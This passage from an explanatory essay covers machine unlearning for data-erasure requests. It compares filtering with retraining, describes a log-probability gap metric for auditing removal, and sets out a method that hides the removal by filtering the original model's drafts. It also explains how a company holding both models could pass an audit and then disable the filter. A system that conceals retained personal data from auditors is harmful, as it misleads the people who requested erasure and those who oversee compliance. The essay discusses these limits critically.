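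Proponents' best argument for suppression is that a model may still produce information after the data containing it has been removed. A model retrained without a certain phone number could still generate it because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A model trained without one patient's records might infer the patient's illness from similar people's records and a few details in the prompt. A filter may therefore serve someone who mainly wants to stop a system from discussing their health better than retraining would. Someone worried about a leak needs the data out of the weights. A company could do both by filtering from the day of the request until the next retraining.

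The law is also relevant to the choice between refusing and guessing. If a system replaces Vogt's real profession with a false one, it still makes a statement about her. The EDPB treats information that someone can extract from a model as personal data even if it is inaccurate. A refusal at least doesn't spread a falsehood about a real person.

### What an audit can verify

A person who asks for erasure usually can't check whether it happened. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that companies should be able to produce evidence. The company compares the original model with the edited one on an answer $y$, whose tokens are the set $A$:

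$$G = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\big[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t)-\log p_{\text{edited}}(y_t)\big].$$

If the original model gave each token a probability of 0.9 and the edited model gives it 0.009, the gap $G$ is 4.6. The gap should be large for data someone asked to remove and near zero for everything else. Auditability is the probability that a random forget example has a larger gap than a random retained one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

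On TOFU's 10% split with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, NPO and SimNPO already scored 1.000, but gradient ascent scored only 0.623. For methods that score below 0.95, Tiwary and colleagues add a round of training that raises the gap on forget examples to at least 6, which makes each token of the answer about 400 times less likely than before.

That is far more than retraining would do. In Liu and colleagues' TOFU results for Llama-2-7B-chat, retraining lowered the average probability per token from 0.990 to 0.148, a gap of about 1.9 in natural log. A large gap proves that the edited model treats the requested data differently, but not that the information is gone. Even a very low probability can be misleading, as it was in the models that Hu and colleagues audited.

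The extra training also makes the removal easier for outsiders to detect, so Tiwary and colleagues add a second stage that hides it. The original model drafts each reply, and the edited model serves only to measure the gap between the two models. If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft and tries again without the rejected words. Average scores for retained knowledge rose from 0.63 to 0.96 on the same split, largely because users now got the original model's answers. On news articles, where forgotten and retained text overlap more, the average fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

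The finished system therefore keeps the original model, with all the data it memorized, and filters its output. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone who obtained the weights could use the deliberately widened gap to extract the data that people had asked to have deleted. They advise against using the method on open-weight models.

The evidence also depends on trusting the company, which holds both models and computes the score. With an input-level method, the original and deployed parameters are identical, so if the company measured the gap on plain questions, it would be zero for every example and auditability would be 0.5, no better than chance. If the company measured the gap with the altered input, the result could show that the filter worked on the day of the audit, but the company could switch the filter off the next day.
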